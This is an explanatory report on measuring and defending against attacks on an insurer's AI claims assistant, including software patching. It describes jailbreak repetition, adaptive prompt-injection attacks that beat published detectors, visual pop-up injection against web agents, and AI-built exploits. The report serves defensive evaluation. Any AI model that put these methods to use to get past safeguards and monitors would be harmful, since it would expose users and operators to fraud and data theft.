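The formula holds only if *p* is the same for every goal, which is rarely true. Suppose half the goals have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half are impossible. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each goal the expected success rate is only about 43%, because the impossible half never succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models the chance of success as varying between goals, and estimates that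 variation before projecting to larger numbers of attempts.

The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that they can differ only through randomness in how the attacker writes the prompt or randomness in the model or its defence. If the insurer's testers send one fixed document 100 times to an assistant that always gives the same reply, they have made one attempt. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of tries. A result near 1 means nearly every try produced a new response.

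Making a model's responses more random can raise an attack's success rate over repeated attempts, even when the average attempt is no more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature of two Llama 2 models, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose at much lower temperatures. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance of success where they had almost none before. Many of those requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

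They also sent each of 160 unmodified requests to the smaller model 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The graders differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the small gap suggests that some elaborate methods add little to simple repetition. Testers can separate the effect of an attack method from the effect of repetition by giving the unmodified request as many tries as the attack.

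Counting a goal as broken if any attempt succeeds suits a fraudulent garage that needs only one payment. Someone selling a ready-made attack to other fraudsters needs it to work nearly every time. For that purpose, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. If an attack works 90% of the time, ten independent attempts will all succeed only about 35% of the time.

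### The grader

Attack tests need a grader to decide whether each attempt succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tests eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and compares three graders. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows written instructions to check for refusal and to score how specific and convincing each answer is.

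| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenarios, three models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| No attack, 100 responses to each request, Llama 2 only | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two graders and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contained no refusal, but they didn't help an attacker. For the fictional scenarios, the classifier counted no successes and the language model counted many, so no grader was the strictest on every attack.

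The last row of the table also shows that a model that refuses a request once may still comply on another attempt. Llama 2 scored 0% under every grader when it gave one response to each unmodified request. When it gave 100 responses to each, the language-model grader marked at least one response as harmful for half of the requests, and one author's informal reading put the share at about 42%.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing how many tries each method had. At first, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the fictional scenarios on Vicuna by 64% to 32%. When they gave the fictional scenarios five responses instead of one, and cut the rewriting from five separate searches to one, the fictional scenarios won by 66% to 16%. The researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment or check their graders against independent human labels, so the results don't reliably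 rank the attacks, though they are good evidence that test procedures matter.

The effect of grading errors follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for single attempts:

expected measured rate = (share of real successes the grader catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

If 1% of attacks on the claims assistant really succeed, and a grader catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate is:

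0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 ≈ 0.059, or 5.9%

Nearly all of that is error. Repeated tries make the error worse. A grader that wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successes would report at least one success for about 92% of goals after 50 independent tries, even if no attack ever worked. The same grader can also make more mistakes with one model than with another, so two equally safe models may get different success rates. The ledger shows whether a payment went out, but the insurer still needs a grader for harms such as medical details leaked in a paraphrased reply.

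### What a test with no successes shows

Suppose the testers send 300 documents and none leads to a payment. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, statisticians look for the *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a successful attack, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 such trials, the bound is 1%. At that rate, a garage that could send 100 attack documents would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a success.

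The calculation again assumes independent trials. If the 300 documents are 30 designs sent ten times each, and each design always gives the same result, the testers have only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those tried, so blocking 3,000 copies of one well-known template doesn't lower the bound for an attacker who writes something else.

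### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses attacks collected before the defence existed or without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises each attempt in response to the particular defence. Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, so they suit regression suites, the stored tests that engineers rerun after every change. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed tests are a poor basis for calling a defence robust. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and got past all of them.

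They used four families of attack, which share a loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, selecting the best candidates and updating the search:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model with a reward for each improvement. It had five rounds in each of 32 sessions per target.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite earlier attempts, guided by the target's replies and a critic's score from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries.
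- Human red-teaming took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attack they considered most promising for each defence, so they did not test every attack family against every defence. They tested many of the prompt-injection defences in AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles messages, travel and documents, some of which contain an attacker's text. The table gives search results for two models, with each of seven defences and with none.

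| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed, then adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed, then adaptive | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15%, 90% | 0%, 81% | 39% |
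| PIGuard | Detector | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26%, 94% | 0%, 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28%, 90% | 0%, 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a harmless task and flags matching tool requests | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini column is the clearest example of the problem with fixed tests. The standard attack never worked on that model, even without a defence, so any defence would have got a perfect score.

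The other five defences did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but search attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against both StruQ, another defence built on training, and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Against RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient method 96%. Data Sentinel checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got the model to perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy.

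In the human competition, the measured success rate depended heavily on whether it was counted per submission or per scenario. At most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against models protected by MELON, yet at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attacked. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75% of them, compared with 69% for the search method. Rates per submission can also make a defense look worse than it is. On one model, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was added, probably because of who was submitting and how often rather than any harm done by the filter.

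Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences, but the rates depend on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the rate was below 90% for all seven defences in the table, and Spotlighting cut it from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget to raise these figures. They also found that results vary a good deal between runs of the search, so some of the differences between defences may be due to chance.

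They mostly tested defences singly, except for MetaSecAlign, the main defence they tested in combination, which they paired with each of the seven. The search still succeeded 64% of the time against MetaSecAlign with PIGuard, and 99% of the time against MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting. They add that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem. But no test covered a full programme with payment limits, monitoring and people who respond to alerts. The arithmetic of combined layers shows that adding a different kind of layer can matter more than adding another detector.

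The study also left out defences that make an agent plan all its actions before it reads any outside text. The researchers expected their attacks to fail against these defences in most scenarios, but the defences suit only some tasks. The claims assistant would struggle to plan this way because it has to read an estimate before it knows what the claim needs. The researchers also skipped AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for current agents, so the results don't directly measure attacks on an assistant that makes payments.

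### Adaptive attacks on web agents

Agents that browse the web face a visual form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places misleading content on a page. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built 360 test pages from screenshots of ten real websites for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). Each page shows a pop-up that looks routine, such as a security check, a sign-in notice or a request for permission. The button in the pop-up leads to a file download, a fake login page or a fake authorisation page. The screenshot doesn't show the link's address, so a detector that inspects only the image can't tell where the button leads.

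Half the pages are for browser-use agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields. The other half are for computer-use agents, which see only the screenshot and click on coordinates. Both types of agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights. It could test up to ten versions of a page, including the original, on the defended agent. It could change the wording and background but not the final goal. The researchers then ran the selected page three more times. The table shows how often agents performed the attacker's final action.

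| Defence | Browser-use agent: fixed, then adaptive | Computer-use agent: fixed, then adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3%, not reported | 92.0%, not reported |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9%, 80.6% | 24.3%, 78.3% |
| Other detectors | 87.0–89.3%, 92.0–95.9% | 91.5–92.0%, 95.9–96.9% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70.4%, 74.1% | 60.9%, 88.3% |
| Three versions of a written warning in the prompt | 89.4–93.7%, 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7%, 98.7–99.3% |
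| Worked examples of cautious behaviour in the prompt | 90.9%, 95.2% | 36.9%, 69.8% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent, but adaptation explains only part of that rate. The new fixed pages had already exposed most of the weakness, and most defences failed on them. Two versions of a detector called WARD stopped every attack on browser-use agents in an older benchmark, whose pop-ups state the malicious task openly, but attacks on the new fixed pages succeeded against the same detectors at least 87% of the time.

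Adapting the attack mattered most where a defence had seemed to work. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check of how visually simple the page was, which the plain borders in the test screenshots happened to trigger. When the attacker changed the background, the attack's success rate rose by more than 50 percentage points for both kinds of agent.

Zhang and colleagues then took the pages that had worked in at least two of three runs and showed them, unchanged, to two other models behind the same defences. On browser-use agents, the pages succeeded on average 84.1% of the time with Gemma-4-12B and 94.7% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. On computer-use agents, the averages were 92.2% with Gemma and 83.9% with Muse-Glimmer. An attacker can therefore develop pages against one agent and use them on another without sending the second any test queries. But these rates cover only pages that had already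 worked on the first model, and all three models are fairly small. The ten-round budget is also low, so the main results are not upper limits on what an attacker could achieve.

### Whether worst-case tests overstate the risk

A security manager could object that real attackers don't get 800 queries and a description of the defence. Each email to the claims assistant takes time, the insurer can limit how many it accepts from one sender, and a failed attempt may lead an investigator to the garage. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack requires, because they wanted to learn whether a defence works at all. Their search also used the detectors' confidence scores, which the garage would never see.

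Detection makes a large difference. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good, and otherwise has no effect. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

Without detection, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. A high success rate in a test that doesn't limit the attacker is therefore a poor predictor of ordinary losses. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors they broke can still block unsophisticated attackers.

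The reply is weaker as a reason to skip adaptive tests. An attacker who can use five identities in turn, each until it is shut out, raises the 9% to about 38%. The transfer results suggest that attackers can do much of the practice elsewhere, and a fraud ring can download the insurer's language model from the same public site the insurer used. The attack may also take little effort. Successful searches against AgentDojo took a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented computers shouldn't count as secure in the way good encryption does.

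The insurer can run both kinds of test, one with the garage's budget and one without limits. If only the unlimited attack succeeds, the insurer depends on keeping attackers slow, ignorant or afraid of being caught, and should check that its rate limits and monitoring do this.

### Measures that a success rate omits

The time to detection runs from the attacker's first action to the first alert that someone acts on. A fraud that takes up to £2,000 a day can cost £10,000 over five days, although it still counts as one successful attack. Testers should report undetected attacks separately. If analysts catch seven of ten attacks in a median of three hours and miss the other three, reporting only the median makes the monitoring look much better than it is.

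Harm can be measured in pounds, files or stages of an attack. Zhang and colleagues record whether an agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it and completes the final action. On the older benchmark, undefended browser-use agents tried to follow the injected instruction in 98.8% of runs but completed the harmful action in only 35.1%, mostly because they couldn't manage attacks with several steps. These agents had no defence, so their failures aren't evidence that one worked, and a more capable agent might complete the attack. Even the final stage in the new benchmark is only a proxy for harm. For a false login page, it shows that the agent typed something, which may not have been a working password.

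Attacker effort includes time, money, computing and skill as well as the number of tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* calculates the expected number of queries to the first success from stored results. If *M* tries at a goal include *s* successes, the first success in a random ordering comes on average at position (*M* + 1) ÷ (*s* + 1). Four successes in 100 tries give 101 ÷ 5, or about 20. Goals that nobody achieved have no such number, so a median that omits them, like the 13 to 110 queries above, understates the effort of a typical attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting effort and severity separately, because a combined score would hide which of them had changed.

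An insurer that looks only at the attack success rate misses the false alarms that disrupt honest customers. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the browser-use agent. Zhang and colleagues retrained one WARD detector on their own attack pages, which cut the success of the fixed attacks to zero but raised false alarms on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 76.7% with the browser-use agent and 38.9% with the computer-use agent.

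Some of the harmless examples need to resemble attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on innocent questions with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to watch for. On one model, the paper's detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of these suspicious-looking ones. On another model, it caught 85% of jailbreaks adapted to evade it, although the same team designed both the detector and that attack. The insurer could build a similar set from genuine emails that mention fraud, changed bank details or urgent payments.

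## Patching the software around the model

The claims assistant's inference server is ordinary software, and so are its mail reader, its image library and the many packages they depend on. When someone finds a flaw in one of these, the developers usually publish a corrected version for the insurer to install. Attackers can use that release to locate the flaw, so servers still running the old version become easier targets. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can exploit a vulnerability in an unpatched system. The insurer wants to keep this window short without installing a patch that breaks the assistant or a fake one planted by an attacker.

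### From inventory to verification

Suppose the developers of the inference server publish an advisory, a notice that describes a flaw, lists the affected versions and names the version that fixes it. According to the advisory, anyone who can connect to the server can run commands on it by sending a specially written request.

The insurer can patch only the software it knows it runs, so patching starts with the asset inventory. The inventory lists three inference servers, two that handle customers' emails and one for tests, with the version on each. It also needs to list the packages on each server, including those installed automatically as dependencies. Engineers call this list a software bill of materials, and with it they can check in a minute whether the insurer runs a given package, instead of searching every machine.

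Someone then has to read the advisory. The insurer should get notices directly from each project it depends on, because public databases may list a flaw days later. It also needs someone on duty in the evening who can act on the notices.

The exposure check establishes whether the flaw matters on these machines. Engineers compare versions, then find out whether the vulnerable feature is on and who can send data to it. Black Kite's test of the Rapid Reset flaw showed how much a feature being on can matter. The network diagram isn't enough to establish who can send data, so an engineer should try to connect to the inference server from an office laptop and from outside the building.

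The answers determine whether engineers stop other work to patch that night or wait for the weekly maintenance session. They then install the patch on the test server. An update to serving software can change the assistant's behaviour even though the weights stay the same, for example by altering how the server assembles a prompt or where it cuts off a reply. It can also weaken a safeguard. Anthropic's prototype had a bug in this kind of software that let text through after a classifier had flagged it. The engineers therefore rerun the regression suite, which includes stored attacks, and a batch of ordinary claims.

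In a staged rollout, one live server gets the patch first and handles a small share of the email for an hour or two. If replies slow down or payments fail, engineers can return to the old version. That brings the flaw back, so they need some other protection in place first.

After patching, engineers should verify that the fix took effect. A server may keep running the old program from memory until someone restarts it, and an automatic system may later start a new copy from an old image. Engineers should check which version each server is running and test each one with a harmless form of the attack. They should also look for signs of intrusion from before the patch, because patching does not remove an intruder who already has access.

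### Deciding what to fix first

The usual severity score, CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), runs from 0 to 10. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) gives 9.3 to a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents. The score reflects judgements that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no account, and doesn't have to trick a user or wait for unusual conditions. A successful attacker gains a high degree of access to the server's data and control over its operation. The scorers rated the harm to other connected systems as low.

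That last rating may be too low for many installations, because Langflow servers commonly hold keys to databases and cloud accounts. A base score rates the flaw itself, without accounting for the insurer's network. A flaw rated 9.8 on a server that only one other machine can reach may be less urgent than one rated 7.5 on a public website.

Two other sources help estimate how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. CVELogic's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) gives both for the Langflow flaw. Its EPSS score is 24.65%, higher than the scores of about 96% of other vulnerabilities, and it has been in the KEV catalogue since 25 March 2026. Someone who read only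 the EPSS score might think there was a one-in-four chance of exploitation when attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

The table lists four invented flaws that the insurer might face in the same week. In this example, a developer has built a prototype of the assistant with Langflow and left it open to the internet.

| Flaw | Severity | In the KEV catalogue | Who can reach the faulty code | Order of work |
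|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands on the inference server | 9.8 | No | Only the application code | 4 |
| Running commands on the Langflow prototype | 9.3 | No | Anyone on the internet | 2 |
| Memory error in the image library | 8.1 | No | Anyone who emails a photograph | 3 |
| Login bypass on the staff's remote-access gateway | 7.5 | Yes | Anyone on the internet | 1 |

If the engineers went by severity alone, they would patch the inference server first and the gateway last. The image library is easy to misjudge because it runs on an internal machine, yet every claimant can send it a file. The prototype ranks second, but a developer can switch it off in a few minutes, so the insurer should do that now and patch it later. The inference server can wait a few days only if the exposure check was right, because if office laptops can reach it, one infected laptop is enough for an attack.

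### The Langflow flaw of March 2026

People use Langflow to assemble agents and document-search systems by connecting boxes on a screen. They can make these "flows" public, and one address on the server lets visitors build a public flow without an account. stack.watch's *Langflow RCE via build_public_tmp UE before 1.9* explains that this address also accepted a flow definition from the visitor. A definition can contain Python code, and the server ran that code without isolating it from the rest of the machine. Langflow's developers had fixed an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login at a different address. They couldn't do the same here because the feature is for people without a login.

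The project published its advisory on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, the security company Sysdig had set up decoy servers running vulnerable versions. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on them came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. No exploit was publicly available on GitHub, but the advisory named the vulnerable address and described how to insert code, which was enough to build one. Staff at a London insurer who read the advisory at nine the next morning would have had about seven hours to act.

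The earliest attackers ran a harmless command to see which servers were vulnerable. Others then listed directories and tried to install more software. At 20:55, less than 25 hours after the advisory, one of them copied a decoy's environment variables, the settings where a typical Langflow server keeps its database passwords and keys for AI and cloud services.

Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses in the first 48 hours. It thinks four of them probably belonged to one operator and the other two to another. The 20 hours are the time to the first attack on a set of decoys, so the average exposed server may have had longer, but an owner can't know in advance whether their server will be among the first.

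| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the first recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Langflow project publishes the advisory | 20 hours before |
| 18 March | Attackers first try to exploit the flaw | 0 |
| 20 March | CVE entry appears, by CVELogic's date | 2 days |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | 7 days |
| 8 April | Deadline for US federal agencies | 21 days |
| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9 | 26 days |

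CISA gave federal civilian agencies 14 days from the catalogue entry to deal with the flaw. An agency that patched on the last permitted day would have met its legal duty, but its exposure window could have been:

8 April − 18 March = 21 days

The patching deadline fell 22 days after the advisory. CISA gave agencies 14 days from the date it added the flaw to its catalogue, which was eight days after the advisory. An agency that waited for the listing was therefore open to attack for those eight days before its official countdown began.

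Even an agency that acted on the first day could have installed a vulnerable version, because several sources named the wrong one as the fix. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), researchers at the security company JFrog, report in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that the release notes for version 1.8.2, the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database all listed 1.8.2 as fixed. The maintainers' own advisory named 1.9.0, which they hadn't released. The researchers found no fix in the changes for 1.8.2, and a public exploit worked against both the Python package and the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs to run.

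The maintainers confirmed the mistake and corrected the list of affected versions after the researchers contacted them. As of 26 March, no official release contained the fix. Users asking for a safe version had just received a Docker image of 1.8.2, and a team that installed it could have considered the flaw fixed while still being open to attack. NewReleases' *github langflow-ai/langflow 1.8.4* lists automated tests and documentation changes for the next release, but no fix for this flaw.

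Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 on 13 April, five days after the federal deadline. The announcement describes a built-in assistant, new deployment tools and renamed data types, but doesn't mention the flaw, so someone who skimmed it for security news could have missed the most urgent reason to update. Agencies could still have met the deadline without an official patch, because CISA usually tells them to apply the supplier's mitigations or stop using the product if none are available.

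### Langflow's later flaws

Users had another reason to install version 1.9 besides the March flaw. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN338* (2026) relayed a 24 March advisory about another critical flaw in Langflow, which let people with an account run code through the checking step of an AI assistant feature. It also listed 1.9.0 as the fixed version. Users therefore faced two published critical flaws with no finished release that fixed them.

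By June 2026, attackers had exploited three Langflow flaws that year, according to The Stack (2026). The third, CVE-2026-5027, was in the file upload feature. Langflow didn't check the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could put "../" ("go up one folder") in a name and write the file anywhere on the server that Langflow could reach. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said on 9 June that attackers had used the flaw to place what looked like test files on the company's decoys. A week after the first reports of exploitation, CISA hadn't added the flaw to the KEV catalogue.

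The security company Tenable had reported this flaw to the maintainers in January. The Stack names version 1.9.0, which Langflow announced in April, as the fixed version. On those dates the fix took about three months, although The Stack says it took six. Even three months is slow for a flaw that lets a stranger write files to a server.

This time, the fix had been available for eight weeks when Condon reported the attacks, so anyone who installed 1.9 in April because of the March flaw was already protected. The Stack cites a count of 7,000 Langflow installations exposed to the internet and quotes a security executive who notes that the software comes with login switched off. He says such servers stay unpatched because a team puts one online to demonstrate an idea and nobody is responsible for it afterwards.

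### Programs that turn patches into attacks

The Langflow attackers worked from a written description of the flaw, but attackers can also find a flaw from the patch alone. They compare the program before and after the update, find the lines that changed and work out what was wrong with the old ones. This used to take a skilled person hours or weeks. In November 2026, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* reported that attackers were using language models to scan software updates continuously, identify the flaw each one fixes and build an attack, all without human involvement.

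Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server that an attacker had left open. It held a program called exploit_agent, connected to several language models. The program compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch announcement, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords and planting webshells, small programs that let an intruder return. One file contained Russian comments, and the victims' data suggested that the attacker was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

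Patched flaws suit this kind of automation. Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the attacker starts from a limited set of material, such as two versions of the code, release notes and published research. The search for an unknown flaw is much broader.

The case is good evidence that someone has built and used such a program, but weaker evidence of how well it works. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gave no number of victims and didn't establish that an exploit written by the program had led to the stolen data. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, a senior Google analyst went somewhat further, calling it the first case Google had identified in which an attacker automated finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to break into organisations.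 As recently as September, the same Google group had reported that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind. Google sells a service for defending against such attacks.

In late August 2026, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. Infobae reports that after the flaws became public, researchers at the security company Huntress and elsewhere used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Four days later, another security company, GreyNoise, reported a campaign against hundreds of organisations by an attacker who had probably used such models to build the exploits and the target list. The attacker went from first access to control of the main administrator account within minutes.

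Language models also produce exploits that don't work. After the developers of the PHP programming language patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, and researchers had to check them one by one. The insurer should be careful with a rule that moves a flaw to the top of the list whenever someone publishes an exploit. An engineer can first run the exploit on an isolated test server or wait for a trusted researcher to confirm that it works.

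### What faster attacks mean for deadlines

If the insurer's policy allows 14 days to install a critical patch and attacks start 20 hours after the advisory, a team that uses the full period leaves its server exposed to attack for about 13 days. Cutting the limit to two days reduces this to 28 hours. Only a limit below 20 hours would have required patching before the first recorded Langflow attack, and in March no official patch existed.

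Average times to exploitation should be read with care. Sysdig, citing the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs, reports that the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Sysdig also puts the median time to install patches at about 20 days. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days. A negative figure means that attackers exploited some flaws before a patch was available, and a few flaws exploited secretly for months can lower the mean considerably. These averages can include only flaws with a recorded attack, and most published vulnerabilities never have one. They justify acting quickly on flaws like Langflow's, but not installing every patch within hours.

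Faster patching also can't help against attacks that come before the patch. Help Net Security, citing Google's figures, reports 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. August may have been unusual, but Infobae gives an average of 11 a month for 2026, which is still higher than in 2025.

The insurer therefore needs two deadlines for a serious flaw that outsiders can reach. The first, perhaps four hours, is for limiting access to the vulnerable server, which the team can do before a patch is released. The second is for installing and verifying the patch, and it can allow time for proper tests because limiting access has already reduced the danger. With a single deadline measured in days, the team would have to either leave the server open during testing or skip the tests.

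### Legal duties

CISA's deadlines bind only American federal civilian agencies. The insurer can still use the KEV catalogue as a minimum list of flaws to patch, since attackers have already exploited every flaw in it. But both Langflow cases show that a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety.

From 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and any steps they can take. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents, but the final report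 is due a month after the fuller notification.

These duties also cover products that were already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements, including those on handling vulnerabilities and supplying security updates, apply only from 11 December 2027. The March attacks on Langflow happened before the reporting duties began, and the Act would in any case apply differently to free software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

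Running a claims assistant for its own use does not make the insurer a manufacturer, so the Act gives it no deadline for installing patches. It may benefit as a customer, because a supplier of commercial serving software now has to report an exploited flaw within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, though that could be long after the first attack.

### When the update is the attack

A team that installs every new version immediately has a very short exposure window, but it also installs malicious versions immediately. In March 2026, Mercor installed a compromised version of LiteLLM during the 40 minutes it was available.

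Forty minutes sounds too short to matter, but automated systems download packages all day. Suppose the insurer has one system that fetches the newest version of everything once a day, at a random time. The chance that it does so during a given 40-minute period is:

40 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%

If 20 systems do the same at independent times, the chance that at least one of them installs the malicious version is:

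1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰ ≈ 0.43, or 43%

Attackers choose AI packages partly because these programs often hold keys for many other services, as the Langflow attackers knew. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that began to target AI environments and the packages they depend on to get into companies. Google's analysts found attempts to move from the compromised AI software to the wider network, which could let the attackers demand a ransom.

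The longer an organization waits to install updates, the more time researchers have to notice a poisoned package, but the more time attackers have to exploit an unpatched flaw. A rule of waiting 24 hours before installing anything new would have protected the insurer from the malicious LiteLLM version, which was available for less than an hour. The same rule applied to an urgent fix for a flaw like Langflow's would leave the server exposed for about four hours after attacks began.

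### Combining speed with trust

Version pinning prevents packages from changing by accident. Engineers list the exact version of every package, with a fingerprint of each file, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. A new release, good or bad, reaches the inference server only after someone changes the list. If nobody does, any vulnerabilities in the pinned versions remain indefinitely, so engineers also need to monitor the advisories from the second step of the procedure.

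A valid signature shows that someone with access to the publisher's signing key approved the file, which protects against forged copies on download sites. It doesn't help if attackers have stolen the key or taken over the system that builds and signs releases, because the malicious version will then have a valid signature. Pinning and signatures also don't cover files that aren't packages. Help Net Security reports that suspected North Korean attackers altered a settings file in companies' code repositories so that starting the programming assistant Claude Code downloaded a backdoor. Reviewers need to treat changes to such files as changes to the program.

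Staged rollout limits the damage from an undetected problem. If the first server to receive an update has its own narrow credentials and starts connecting to an unknown address, the insurer has to replace only one set of keys. But running an update on one server for an hour mainly catches faults and crude attacks, and is a weak test for malicious code that waits a week before acting.

Compensating controls can protect the server while these checks are carried out. For the Langflow prototype, Sysdig recommends blocking the vulnerable address or switching off public flows, and putting the server behind a firewall or a login. The insurer could do any of these on the first morning. Blocking only the vulnerable address disrupts the least work, but it is enough only if the advisory named every route to the flaw. Taking the whole server off the internet also protects against undiscovered routes,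 and it would inconvenience few people because a prototype has few users.

Restricting outgoing traffic provides a second barrier. Every attacker Sysdig recorded ran a command on the server and then sent the result to an outside machine over the web. If the prototype can connect only to its model provider and its database, those transfers should fail, though an attacker who expects this may find a way through one of the permitted services. The same restriction could interrupt a malicious package that sends passwords to its creator. Sysdig also recommends alerts for behaviour such as reading password files, because these alerts don't depend on knowing the particular flaw. Sysdig sells such alerting products, but the reasoning applies to other suppliers' tools too.

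No official fix was available in late March, so JFrog researchers recommended replacing Langflow with its nightly version, an automatic daily build of unfinished work. This left users with a hard choice between patching quickly and waiting for a release they could trust more. The researchers had attacked one nightly build, 1.9.0.dev18, and the exploit failed, but the published installation command installed the newest nightly version, whether or not it had been tested. An insurer with only a Langflow prototype to protect would have done better to take it offline until the finished release came out. If it needed to keep Langflow running, it could have pinned 1.9.0.dev18.

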